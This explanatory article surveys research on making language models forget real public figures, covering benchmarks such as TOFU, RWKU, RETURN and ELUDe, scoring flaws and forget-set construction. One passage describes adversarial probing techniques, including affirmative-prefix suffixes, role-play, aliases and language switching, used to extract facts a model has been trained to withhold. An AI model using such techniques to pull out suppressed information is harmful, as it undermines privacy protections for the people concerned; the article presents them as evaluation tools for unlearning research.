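# Making Language Models Forget Famous People They Learned About in Pretraining

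## What does it mean for a language model to forget a famous person?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain information. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It learns to do this in pretraining, a long first round of training that adjusts the model's weights, billions of internal numbers, to fit a very large body of writing. Much of that writing is about public figures, so a finished model can usually answer questions about where a pop star grew up or which company an investor founded. The goal of the research described here is to remove a finished model's knowledge of one such person, the target, without changing anything else.

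"Know" and "forget" are shorthand. A model knows that the American investor Mark Cuban comes from Pittsburgh in the sense that it assigns a high probability to "Pittsburgh" after a question about his birthplace. The weights contain no entry under his name that an engineer could look up and delete.

The legal motive for the work is the right to erasure in Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists this right among the laws behind the demand for unlearning. Researchers experiment on celebrities because models know them well, which is the reason given in *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests on 200 famous people. They do not choose celebrities for being the people most likely to have their data deleted.

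An experiment needs two sets of text. The forget set contains the passages or questions about the target that researchers use to make the model forget. The retain set contains material on other subjects, and training on it alongside the forget set helps preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, call the retain set a proxy, which seems apt because it is a small sample of everything the model should keep. Researchers also measure general capability, meaning performance on tasks unrelated to the target, such as exam questions, reasoning, trivia and fluent writing. These tests are needed because scrambling all of a model's weights would make it forget Mark Cuban, but would also destroy its other abilities.

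### How a model comes to know a public figure

A model learns facts about a celebrity from many documents, and the number of documents matters a great deal. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, got 25% of the questions right when there were about ten such documents and above 55% when there were about 10,000. The count is rough, since in a sample of 300 of these documents, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. But the pattern held across models and datasets, and *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same dependence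 on frequency in many languages, starting early in pretraining.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how a single exposure to a fact affects a model. They took intermediate versions of OLMo, whose training data is public, and resumed pretraining with a few added passages about fictional entities. In one condition the model trained on the same passage ten times, 100 training steps apart; in another it trained on a different paraphrase each time. Each exposure raised the probability of the correct words almost immediately. The probability then fell as the model trained on other text, until the next exposure raised it again. Verbatim repeats produced larger increases and faster decay than paraphrases, and the two conditions ended at about the same level. On this account, a model retains a fact if the training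 text keeps restating it, as it does with facts about celebrities.

Passages that restate a fact about a person also contain other facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) give the example of a passage that names an invented airline pilot's son and also gives the pilot's year of birth, wife and other children. They taught models 862 facts about 100 invented people and then tried to remove 100 of the facts. This was much harder when the fact to remove shared a paragraph with facts to keep. They also point out that there may be no piece of training text that contains only the unwanted fact. Their models learned these facts in a short later round of training, not in pretraining, so applying the result to celebrities is an extrapolation. It is a fairly safe one, because encyclopedia articles and newspaper profiles consist of paragraphs of mixed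 facts.

That short later round of training on a small, chosen dataset is called fine-tuning. Unlike with pretraining, the researcher already has the file the facts came from and an earlier copy of the model without them. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) study models that take images as well as text. They prove that restoring the earlier weights removes fine-tuned knowledge without harming what the model knew before. For pretrained knowledge, nobody has such a copy, and under the proof's assumptions any successful removal must lower the model's score on other concepts. The lower bound on that drop rises with the amount of forgetting required. The first result is nearly obvious and the second depends on its assumptions, but Chew and colleagues also found in experiments that fine-tuned facts disappeared much sooner than pretrained ones under identical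 settings.

*PreUnlearn* (2026) names the two kinds of experiment that follow from this. In "fine-tuning-then-unlearning", researchers first teach the model something and then remove part of it. In "direct unlearning", they try to remove something the pretrained model already knows.

### The retrained model that nobody can build

Both kinds of experiment share an ideal: a model trained from scratch on the same data with the target's data left out. Ren and colleagues write $p_0$ for the probabilities that the original model gives to possible answers, $p^*$ for those of the retrained model and $p_u$ for those of the unlearned one. Unlearning then means finding

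$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where $D$ is some measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities and $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of results that a given method can produce.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that the field uses the word "unlearning" too freely, describes two ways an unlearned model can fail to match one retrained without the deleted data. If the unlearned model still has an ability that the retrained model lacks, some influence of the deleted data remains. Unlearning also should not suppress an ability that the retrained model has. A model that has forgotten Mark Cuban but can no longer answer questions about Pittsburgh has therefore failed too, because a retrained model could still learn about Pittsburgh from the many texts that never mention him.

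For a celebrity in a large model, $p^*$ cannot be obtained in practice. Papers usually cite the expense, since pretraining a large model again for each request would be absurdly expensive. But even a laboratory with unlimited money would need a list of the documents to leave out. Jin and colleagues compare finding them to "searching for a needle in a haystack", and outsiders cannot search at all for most open models, because the makers do not release the pretraining text. *PULSE* (2025), another set of tests for models that handle images, has to infer that a celebrity was in the training data from how well the model answers questions about that person.

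Even with access to the training data, searching for a person's name is not enough to find the texts about them. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. Documents call the team "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team", and "Buffalo" is also a city. To trace such references, the researchers ran software over English Wikipedia that identifies which person or thing each name, pronoun or description refers to. The main steps took five days on eight high-end graphics processors, for a corpus about a thousandth the size of the one used to train OLMo-2, a recent open model. Searching for strings of text took less computation but was far less accurate. As it retrieved more passages, the share that were about the right entity fell as low as 27%, compared with more than 97% for the researchers' own method. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided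 Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses only texts that contain the target's name as its forget set, and acknowledges that this may leave out texts that are only implicitly about the person.

Even if we had a list of every document that mentions a famous person, it is not obvious that anyone would want a model retrained without those documents. Kandpal and colleagues ran a similar experiment with trivia facts instead of a person. They grouped questions by how many relevant documents each had, picked 100 questions from each group, deleted every relevant document from the corpus, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. On questions that had once had many relevant documents, this model did significantly worse than one trained on the full corpus, so deletion does work, but it also removed about 30% of the corpus. Forgetting one celebrity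 would require a smaller cut than several hundred trivia questions did. But leaving out every document that mentions a recent American president would remove a good part of a decade's political news, and the resulting model would differ from the original in much more than its knowledge of that president.

### TOFU and its invented authors

Writing about former presidents and global pop stars, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) ask in *TOFU*, "what does it even mean to forget them?" They instead built the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU) around 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. It remains one of the standard tests in the field.

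GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the biographies. Its first attempt, from a loose prompt, gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s, very often 1975, and book titles full of "echoes" and "whispers". The researchers therefore fixed each author's attributes in advance, including birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' professions. They then fine-tuned existing models on the 4,000 pairs for five passes. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 0.36 to 0.98 on ROUGE, which here measures the share of the reference answer's words that appear, in order, in the model's answer. The model presumably scored 0.36 before learning about these invented people because the reference answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question, so any fluent reply earns some credit.

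The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the rest form the retain set. TOFU is valuable because researchers can build the ideal model, or something very near it, by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on the retained authors alone. This reference model never saw the forgotten authors, and making it takes only another short fine-tuning run.

Maini and colleagues use a truth ratio to compare an unlearned model with the reference model, which was never trained on the forgotten authors. For each question about a forgotten author, they divide the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, adjusting for length. A model that still has the fact gives the right answer a higher probability, so its ratio is low. They then use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the ratios from the two models could come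 from the same distribution. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the models. Before any unlearning, with 20 authors in the forget set, the p-value was around 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

A second score, model utility, combines results on the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. Maini and colleagues tried four simple unlearning methods. None reached the 0.05 threshold when there were two authors to forget. Some did when there were more, but by then the models had become unusable.

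TOFU imitates a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Its makers chose this case because they expect people to exercise the right to be forgotten mostly over documents that are rare in the training data. The model is trained on each fact about a TOFU author five times, always in the same words, whereas the trivia facts that Kandpal and colleagues traced were often supported by between 100 and 100,000 documents. This difference matters for unlearning as well as learning, because how often a fact appears in the pretraining data affects how well it can be removed, as Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach found in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025).

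### Gone, withheld or replaced

With a real person and no reference model, researchers rely mostly on the model's answers, and the same answer can have different causes. Jin and colleagues print a test item that asks an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 to fill in the Pennsylvania town where Mark Cuban was born. The original model answers Pittsburgh.

If the fact were gone, only the question itself could lead the model to favor Pittsburgh. The model might express doubt or guess. Since the question names the state, a guess could easily be Philadelphia or Pittsburgh. A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence of whether the model still has the fact.

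A fact can also remain in a model's weights without appearing in its answers. Jin and colleagues put an instruction before the question, telling the model to answer as if it had never known about Cuban. It replied, "I'm not familiar with that information." The instruction didn't change the weights, so the fact was still in them. Rejection tuning does change the weights, by training the model to reply "I do not know" to questions about the target. After this training, the model declined to name the university to which Cuban transferred, but it still filled in Pittsburgh as his birthplace.

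After gradient ascent, which reverses training to make the forget set's text less probable, the model answered "Indiana", replacing the true fact with a false one. This is not forgetting in the strict sense either, because the retrained ideal would have no particular reason to connect Cuban with Indiana. Cuban studied at Indiana University, and after gradient ascent the model still correctly named that university when asked about his transfer. This is only one example, but the error looks more like a misplaced true fact than a lack of facts.

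Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge or suppress it. Gradient ascent and related methods aim at removal. Training a model to refuse or to give incorrect answers counts as suppression, because it changes only the model's output and may leave the facts encoded in the weights. The distinction matters in practice because a data protection law may require removal, while a company that wants to keep a chatbot off a dangerous subject may be content with suppression. However, a method may not do what its designers intended, and Ren and colleagues cite a growing body of work suggesting that many methods meant to remove knowledge in fact suppress it. Refusals are especially hard to interpret. Maini and colleagues observe that if a model declines every question about a person, its answers cannot show whether the information can still be extracted.

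## How is forgetting tested on people a model already knows?

The questions about Mark Cuban come from RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), a public collection of about 24,500 questions that Jin and colleagues assembled in April 2024 and presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that year. They had no retrained model to compare with, so they had to decide which facts count as knowledge of a person and then confirm that models had learned those facts before any unlearning.

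### Building the questions

Jin and colleagues started with the polling company YouGov's ranking of the most famous people of all time, matched the names to Wikipedia articles, and kept the 200 people whose articles had the most page views, including Stephen King, Warren Buffett and Taylor Swift. Each name comes with a one-line description to distinguish the person from others with the same name. King's describes him as an American author known as the "King of Horror".

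Page views show what readers look up, which is only a rough guide to what a model learned in pretraining. The researchers therefore tested four models directly: Llama 3 8B, two sizes of its predecessor Llama 2, and Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. They measured how often each model, continuing from the start of a passage, reproduced the original wording exactly. They also computed the average negative log-likelihood of the passage,

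$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $T$ is the length of the passage in words or word pieces and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th one after reading those before it. The value is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words that actually follow.

The comparison covered passages about the 200 people, passages from little-read Wikipedia articles, passages from articles too recent for the models to have trained on, and samples from C4, a large collection of web text. On all four models, the passages about famous people scored as the best memorized. The recent articles are the most useful comparison because a fluent model can guess a fair amount of any encyclopedia article without having read it. The check treated the 200 people as a group, so it could not show whether a model knows a particular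 fact, such as the maiden name of Stephen King's mother, which is one of RWKU's questions.

To test individual facts, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo passages from each person's Wikipedia article and had it write more questions than they needed, each with a single short answer. They then put the questions to Llama 3 8B and kept only those it answered correctly. For example, they dropped a question about which award King had won besides the Bram Stoker because Llama 3 answered "Hugo" instead of "August Derleth". Students checked the format of the remaining questions by hand. In a random sample of 1,000 finished questions, GPT-4 judged 98.7% to be accurate and human checkers 99.1%.

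RWKU has 13,131 questions about the targets, or forget probes, in three levels:

- **Fill-in-the-blank (3,268).** These stay close to Wikipedia's wording, as in "Stephen King was born in ___, Maine."
- **Plain questions (2,879).** These rephrase the facts, for instance by asking which pseudonym King has published under.
- **Adversarial questions (6,984).** These try to coax out an answer that the model might otherwise withhold.

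The adversarial questions use nine techniques. Some add a request before the question or a phrase such as "Sure, here is the answer:" after it. Others offer multiple choices, give background about the target, or include another question about the target with its answer. The user may also take on a role, replace names with aliases, or ask in Spanish, French or German. In a reverse query, the question describes the target and the answer is the target's name.

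The 13,131 forget probes come to about 66 per person, but they cover far fewer than 66 facts about each. Among the few dozen Stephen King probes that Jin and colleagues print as samples, four have his pseudonym, Richard Bachman, as the answer and three have his first novel, *Carrie*. This repetition helps show whether a fact that seems forgotten comes back under a different wording, but it also means that the results are not independent of one another.

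RWKU supplies no forget set or retain set. A researcher starts with the target's name and description and the original model, and has to find or generate everything else. Jin and colleagues leave out a forget set because the original training text is hard to find, and because feeding sensitive text to a model again in order to remove it could leak that text a second time. They leave out a retain set because a small one can skew the model towards its contents. Their public code does include texts about the targets, though, generated by Llama 3 and by Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, so that others can repeat the experiments.

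### Where knowledge of Stephen King ends

A further 11,379 "neighbour" questions, about 57 per person, cover things the model should still know. Jin and colleagues chose topics linked from each target's Wikipedia page, using popularity and GPT-4's help to select them. GPT-4 then wrote the questions, with instructions not to involve the target.

After unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to say who wrote *The Shining*. It should still be able to say that Jack Nicholson played Jack Torrance in the film, because that is a fact about Stanley Kubrick's film rather than about King.

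Retraining without the documents that mention King would produce a different boundary, because it would also remove many articles about the film. RWKU separates individual facts rather than whole documents. This seems closer to what a person asking to be forgotten would want, but it is a stricter requirement than matching a retrained model, and someone has to decide which facts the model should forget and which it should keep.

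Some of those decisions look wrong. One of the forget probes for King asks who wrote *Lord of the Flies*, a novel that influenced him. A model that had never heard of King should still answer William Golding, yet RWKU counts that correct answer as a failure to forget. The human checkers' 99.1% doesn't rule out such cases, since "William Golding" is accurate. Some neighbour questions are weak too. One asks for the missing word in "Rita Hayworth and ___ Redemption", the title of the novella behind *The Shawshank Redemption*, and the answer is already in the question.

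### Scoring by shared words

RWKU scores answers to both kinds of question by ROUGE-L recall, the same word-overlap score as in TOFU. The shared words must come in the same order but need not be side by side:

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{length of longest common subsequence}}{\text{number of words in the reference answer}}$$

One reverse query asks for the great-granddaughter of the hotel founder Conrad Hilton. The original Llama 3 gives the reference answer, "Paris Hilton", and scores 2/2, or 1. After Jin and colleagues applied negative preference optimization, a gentler variant of gradient ascent, the model answered that "Paris Bennett, the American Idol contestant, is the great-granddaughter of Conrad Hilton". This answer also scores 1 because it contains "Paris" and "Hilton" in the right order, so the measure detects no forgetting even though the model named the wrong woman.

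A refusal can also score above 0. Another question asks which school Taylor Swift attended in Wyomissing, and the reference answer is "Wyomissing Area Junior/Senior High School", which is six words if the slash separates two of them. Llama 3, told to behave as if it had never known about Swift, replied that it was not familiar with any information about her "attending a school in Wyomissing". The reply contains two of the six words but in the opposite order, so only one counts and the score is 1/6, or about 0.17. It reveals nothing, because both words were in the question. A shorter refusal such as "I don't have the answer to that question" scores 0, as does a false answer or nonsense that shares no words with the reference.

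The opposite error is to give a score of 0 to an answer that states the right fact in different words. One neighbour question asks in what period *The Green Mile* is set, with "Great Depression" as the reference. "The 1930s" would be a good answer but would score 0, which would look like damage from the unlearning. On a forget probe, the same error hides leaked information. When asked for Warren Buffett's year of birth, 1930, a model treated with one of the unlearning methods twice wrote "193" followed by other text. Those answers also score 0, although they reveal three of the four digits.

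Averaging over thousands of questions and comparing a model with its own score before unlearning both reduce the effect of such accidents. But the errors affect some methods more than others. Training a model to refuse produces short replies with few accidental matches, while other methods can produce long, rambling answers that match words in the reference by chance. Recall has no penalty for length, so a model that listed ten cities, one of them Portland, would get full marks for King's birthplace. Small differences between methods on this score therefore mean little unless someone has read the answers.

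### Other people, other scores

Three other datasets from 2024 also test the removal of real people from pretrained models, but they differ in whom to forget and how to score the answers. RETURN, introduced in *Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), has 20 questions about each of 2,492 people. ELUDe, from *OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024), covers just 20 people in much greater depth. The Wikipedia Person Unlearning set, from *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), deliberately excludes celebrities.

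| Dataset | People to forget | Questions about them | Questions to keep answering | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU | 200 very famous people | 13,131 | 11,379 on linked topics | ROUGE-L recall |
| RETURN | Drawn from 466 people Llama 3 knows well | 20 per person | 20 per person on the rest of the 466 | Software that compares meanings |
| ELUDe | 20 people with very popular Wikipedia pages | 15,651 | 90,954 on 144 linked people | Probability, ROUGE-L recall, truth ratio |
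| Wikipedia Person Unlearning | 100 lesser-known people | 476 | 1,826 on linked topics, 493 on unrelated famous people | ROUGE-L and ratings by GPT-4 |

Liu, Zhu and colleagues identified the 466 people by testing how well Llama 3 8B knew each person in RETURN. They took the names in RETURN from PopQA, a set of trivia questions, and had GPT-4 write the 20 questions about each person from the opening summary of their Wikipedia page. They classed a person as deeply memorized if Llama 3 got at least 80% of the questions right. The pages of these 466 people averaged about 68,600 monthly views, against 36,800 for the others in RETURN. RETURN thus covers a wider range of fame than RWKU, and its cut-off ensures that the model has something to forget. But some questions are easy to guess, such as one about Robert Burns's nationality, so a high score doesn't always show detailed knowledge.

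The experiments on RETURN put a tenth of the 466 people in the forget set and the rest in the retain set. They also train on half of each person's questions and test on the other half, which shows whether forgetting spreads to facts outside the training questions. RETURN can detect a model that has started refusing questions about everybody. But the people in the retain set have no particular connection with the targets, so it would probably miss a model that had forgotten the cast of *The Shining* along with Stephen King.

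ELUDe's neighbours are more closely connected to its targets. For each target, Choi and colleagues chose ten people whose Wikipedia pages link to the target's page and are linked from it, preferring pages with many views. Overlaps reduced the 200 neighbours to 144. GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, then wrote as many questions as it could from each paragraph of every page. This produced an average of about 647 questions per person across targets and neighbours, and about 783 per target. That many questions can reveal leftover facts that RWKU's 66 would miss. With only 20 targets, though, one or two unusual people can shift the average. Since all the neighbours are people, the dataset also has no questions devoted to films, books or companies.

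The Wikipedia Person Unlearning set has fewer than five forget questions per person. A typical target is the nineteenth-century German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, and a typical neighbour is Rantzau, his birthplace. Liu, Zhang and colleagues left out celebrities and former American presidents. They considered it impractical to remove facts about these people without damaging the model, because the facts appear in so many documents and involve so many other people and things. They may be right, but good results on people like Wattenbach are therefore weak evidence that a method would work on someone as famous as Taylor Swift.

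Each of the three replaces or supplements ROUGE-L recall. RETURN's software labels the model's answer as following from the reference answer, contradicting it or doing neither, and anything short of a contradiction counts as correct. This handles paraphrases well, but it also lets vague answers pass. Refusals should pass too, since "I can't discuss Robert Burns" contradicts nothing about him. Yet a method that trains the model to refuse cut measured accuracy on the forget set by about 94%, so the software must have labelled most refusals as contradictions. The result is sensible here, but different software might well have labelled the refusals differently.

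ELUDe adds two measures based on the probabilities a model assigns to given answers. They are the length-adjusted probability of the reference answer and TOFU's truth ratio, here with five wrong answers per question. Together they can show that a model still favors the true answer even when it writes something else. For the Wikipedia Person Unlearning set, GPT-4 rates how much each answer reveals, how sensible it is, and whether it states that the information is unavailable. These ratings distinguish refusals from invented answers and gibberish, all of which can score 0 on ROUGE-L recall. Because GPT-4 also wrote the questions, the researchers repeated the ratings with Llama 3 and got consistent results.

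### What the designs leave out

Filtering the questions through a single model ties RWKU to that model. Before any unlearning, Llama 3 scored 79.6 out of 100 on the forget probes. Mistral 7B, an open model from a French company, scored 58.2, Llama 2 7B scored 53.8 and Phi-3 Mini scored 51.8. Even Llama 3 falls well short of 100 on questions chosen because it had answered them, presumably because its answers vary with the exact prompt. A score of 50 after unlearning would mean a large loss for Llama 3 and almost none for Phi-3. RETURN avoids this problem by reporting the relative drop in accuracy,

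$$\text{forget score} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

Applying the same arithmetic to RWKU's scores would give 0.37 for Llama 3 and 0.03 for Phi-3. The filter also discards facts that Llama 3 learned but didn't produce on one attempt, and the arithmetic can't correct for that. For example, Llama 3 may have learned about the August Derleth award even though it answered "Hugo".

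All four datasets take their facts from Wikipedia, which is a reasonable source of facts that many models share, and their short answers make scoring practical. But the models also learned about celebrities from news, interviews and fan sites, and short factual questions miss much of that. A model might fail every question about King's life and still write a convincing imitation of his prose. Low scores are therefore much stronger evidence that a model has forgotten biographical facts about a person than that it has forgotten everything about them.

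A fixed list of neighbour questions has a similar weakness. RWKU and ELUDe both favor popular neighbours, which models know best, so damage to more obscure ones may go unnoticed. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko et al., 2025) generated test questions to look for such damage, both close to the removed material and further away. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of these questions, which the original model could answer. The questions were generated to find failures, so this figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter them. It does suggest that a model can score well on a standard list despite a lot of damage elsewhere.

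Without a retrained model, it is also unclear what score a successful method should reach. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and drop TOFU's statistical comparison with a reference model, which they call impossible in their setting. They combine their three measures into a forgetting score out of 100, and Llama 3.1 8B already gets 45.5 before any unlearning. On RWKU, a model that never knew about King would still score above 0, because some of its guesses would be right.

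It is also unclear what a model should say when it has forgotten someone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues treat made-up facts as a failure and want the model to admit that it does not know. Their method trains the model to imitate the predictions it makes when the person's name is replaced with another. Averaging these predictions over many substitute names made the model admit ignorance more often. But on TOFU's invented authors, for which a retrained reference model exists, using a single substitute name produced a closer match to that reference. Rewarding "I don't know" may therefore favor models that behave less like a retrained one.

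## What text should be used to make the model forget?

To make a model forget Stephen King, researchers have to train it on text about him. They usually can't get the documents the model learned from, so they create substitute text.

Searching the original training text might not help much. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, tried to stop models from reciting particular songs and books. They found word-for-word fragments of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents from one training collection. Its lyrics also appear in a computer program, a news report on a flash mob and a sandwich review. For each of six models, they picked 50 works to suppress, retrieved overlapping text with a standard search method, and trained the model to forget what the search returned. The number of passages the models were liable to recite fell by an average of 21%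 for the chosen works and 23% for works the models were supposed to keep. Facts about a celebrity may not behave like song lyrics, but they are probably scattered at least as widely.

### A biography from memory or from Wikipedia

Jin and colleagues tried two substitutes. For the first, they told the original model that it knew the person very well and asked it several times for a short biography. For the second, they took passages from the person's Wikipedia page. *RepSelect* (2026), a later paper on unlearning methods, counts 801 of these passages for the first ten people in RWKU, or about 80 per person.

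They then applied gradient ascent to all of a model's weights to make it forget one person at a time. The scores below are ROUGE-L recall out of 100, averaged over 100 people.

| Model | Forget set | Questions about the target | Neighbour questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None (before unlearning) | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| | Self-written biographies | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| | Wikipedia passages | 41.4 | 68.1 |
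| Phi-3 Mini | None (before unlearning) | 51.8 | 58.3 |
| | Self-written biographies | 21.6 | 50.2 |
| | Wikipedia passages | 42.2 | 54.6 |

On Llama 3, the biographies and Wikipedia removed about the same amount of knowledge about the target, but Wikipedia did roughly twice as much damage to neighbouring knowledge. On Phi-3, the biographies removed three times as much as Wikipedia and did somewhat more damage to the neighbours. With the biographies, both models lost more than three points on the target for every point lost on the neighbours. With Wikipedia, Llama 3 lost 1.7 points on the target for every point lost on the neighbours, and Phi-3 lost 2.6.

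Jin and colleagues suggest that a model's own text is closer to what it has memorized, while a Wikipedia page contains a lot of irrelevant material. This is plausible, because King's page names directors, actors and other authors, and gradient ascent lowers the probability of all the words in a passage. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the training also differed. The researchers made four passes through the Wikipedia text and three through the biographies, because the Wikipedia set was fairly small, and they tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

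The biographies are also more repetitive. The two that Jin and colleagues print for King both give his date and place of birth, his mother's name and his wife's name. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes RWKU's forget text as repetitive paragraphs, so it adds no paraphrases. The biographies may work because the model is trained against the same few facts in several wordings, whether or not the biographies match its memory. However, *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) suggests that more varied text may work better, though its evidence comes from unlearning whole subject areas and the Harry Potter novels.

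The biographies also do much worse on one test, in which Jin and colleagues measured Llama 3's loss on passages about the target. Loss rises as the text becomes less probable. Training on Wikipedia passages raised it from 227 to 1,641, while training on the biographies raised it only to 259. A model can therefore fail many questions about King and still assign passages about him nearly the same probability as before. But training on Wikipedia passages also had an unwanted side effect, raising the loss on unrelated passages from 230 to 766.

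Text the model writes itself can also be wrong. One of the King biographies dates *Carrie* to 1973, but the novel came out in 1974. Gradient ascent on that sentence makes "1973" less likely, but its effect on the probability of "1974" isn't obvious.

### Facts left out and facts never learned

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, study two ways a forget set can fail to match a model's knowledge. It can omit facts the model knows, which they call under-unlearning, or include facts the model never learned, which they call out-of-knowledge unlearning.

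They analyze both with a formula for the effect of one small step of gradient ascent. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}_D(\theta)$ its average loss on a set of questions $D$, so that forgetting the answers raises the loss. The gradient $g_D$ points in the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that loss fastest. A step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta + \eta g_F$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on $D$ changes almost linearly:

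$$\mathcal{L}_D(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_D(\theta) + \langle \theta' - \theta,\; g_D \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree and zero when they are perpendicular. Since $\theta' - \theta$ equals $\eta g_F$, the change in loss is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_F(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D \rangle$$

Training on $F$ therefore makes the model forget $D$ to the extent that the two gradients point the same way.

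Suppose the forget set contains some of the facts a model knows about a person and omits others. For the facts in the set, the formula gives $\eta\lVert g_{\text{in}}\rVert^2$, which cannot be negative, so their loss rises. For the omitted facts it gives $\eta\langle g_{\text{in}}, g_{\text{omitted}}\rangle$, which could be anything. Gradient ascent also does some general damage, so Kim and colleagues subtract its effect on facts about other people:

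$$\eta\left(\langle g_{\text{in}}, g_{\text{omitted}}\rangle - \langle g_{\text{in}}, g_{\text{others}}\rangle\right)$$

If this difference is near zero, the model has forgotten the omitted facts no more than it has forgotten facts about other people, so the forgetting has not spread to the rest of the person's biography.

Now suppose the forget set also contains facts the model never learned. Its gradient is then a weighted average, and the damage to facts about other people splits into two parts:

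$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_F(\text{others}) \approx \eta\left(\frac{n_{\text{known}}}{n}\langle g_{\text{known}}, g_{\text{others}}\rangle + \frac{n_{\text{unknown}}}{n}\langle g_{\text{unknown}}, g_{\text{others}}\rangle\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of items in the forget set. The first part is the harm that comes with removing something, and the second is harm without any benefit, because the model had nothing to remove.

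The formula doesn't give the sizes of these inner products, so Kim and colleagues measured them on TOFU's invented authors. They chose 20 authors to forget and divided 15 facts about each into three groups of five. They fine-tuned the model on two of the groups and on everything about the other 180 authors, and left out the third group.

In the first run, the forget set contained only one of the two known groups. After 60 steps of gradient ascent, the average probability of the answers in the forget set had fallen from 0.995 to 0.31. The probability of the omitted answers fell to 0.62, almost the same as the 0.66 for the other 180 authors. Making the model forget five facts about an author therefore affected the other five little more than it affected facts about other authors. The measured gradients were consistent with this, as the difference for omitted facts stayed near zero throughout.

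The second run added the facts the model had never seen. After the same 60 steps, the probability of the known answers in the forget set was 0.29, hardly lower than in the first run, but for the other authors it had dropped to 0.41 instead of 0.66. The unknown facts also accounted for most of the damage in the gradient measurements. They affected the model's written answers less. ROUGE-L recall fell to 0.61 instead of 0.64 for the other authors, and to 0.75 instead of 0.78 for real authors.

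Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to gradient ascent having no specific memory to act on when a fact is unknown, so the update overlaps with everything else. The size of the gradient probably matters too. When a model gives an answer a probability of 0.995, its loss is close to the minimum and the gradient is small, whereas an answer it has never seen produces a large gradient. Models rarely know facts about real people with that much certainty, so the contrast between known and unknown facts may be weaker for celebrities than for TOFU's fictitious authors.

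### Asking the model what it knows

To avoid both failures, Kim and colleagues build the forget set from the model's own recollections, in a procedure called CONFS (short for "confession to forget set"). It takes about four minutes per person and has five stages:

1. **Elicit claims.** The model receives only the person's name and an instruction to list everything it remembers. The researchers repeat this five times.
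2. **Split them into single facts.** GPT-4o turns each claim into a subject, a relation and an object, and breaks up any object that contains several facts.
3. **Probe further.** If the object has attributes of its own, such as a book with a year of publication, the model has to supply one or reply "UNKNOWN".
4. **Write questions.** GPT-4o writes a question for each fact, using only what the model has said.
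5. **Discard unstable answers.** The model answers each question five more times. A separate program estimates how strongly these answers contradict the original one, and the researchers drop the question if the average probability of a contradiction is 0.7 or more.

One claim about Donald Trump reads "Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, B.S. in Economics". CONFS separates this into a university, a school within it, a degree and a subject, then probes for further details. The finished set includes questions about which university Trump attended as an undergraduate, his date of birth, his father's full name and how many times he has married. By comparison, RWKU's own procedure produced questions such as what Trump's most significant achievement as president was and how his communication style affected public trust. An answer to one of those could run to several paragraphs and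 contain few facts about him.

The last stage tests only whether the model answers consistently, so CONFS keeps a question even if the model always gives the same wrong birthplace. Kim and colleagues defend this by arguing that the model would otherwise keep telling users the falsehood. The check also doesn't establish that a fact is about the target. Another of the Trump questions is which trade agreement replaced NAFTA, but the answer is not a fact about Trump, just as the authorship of *Lord of the Flies* is not a fact about King.

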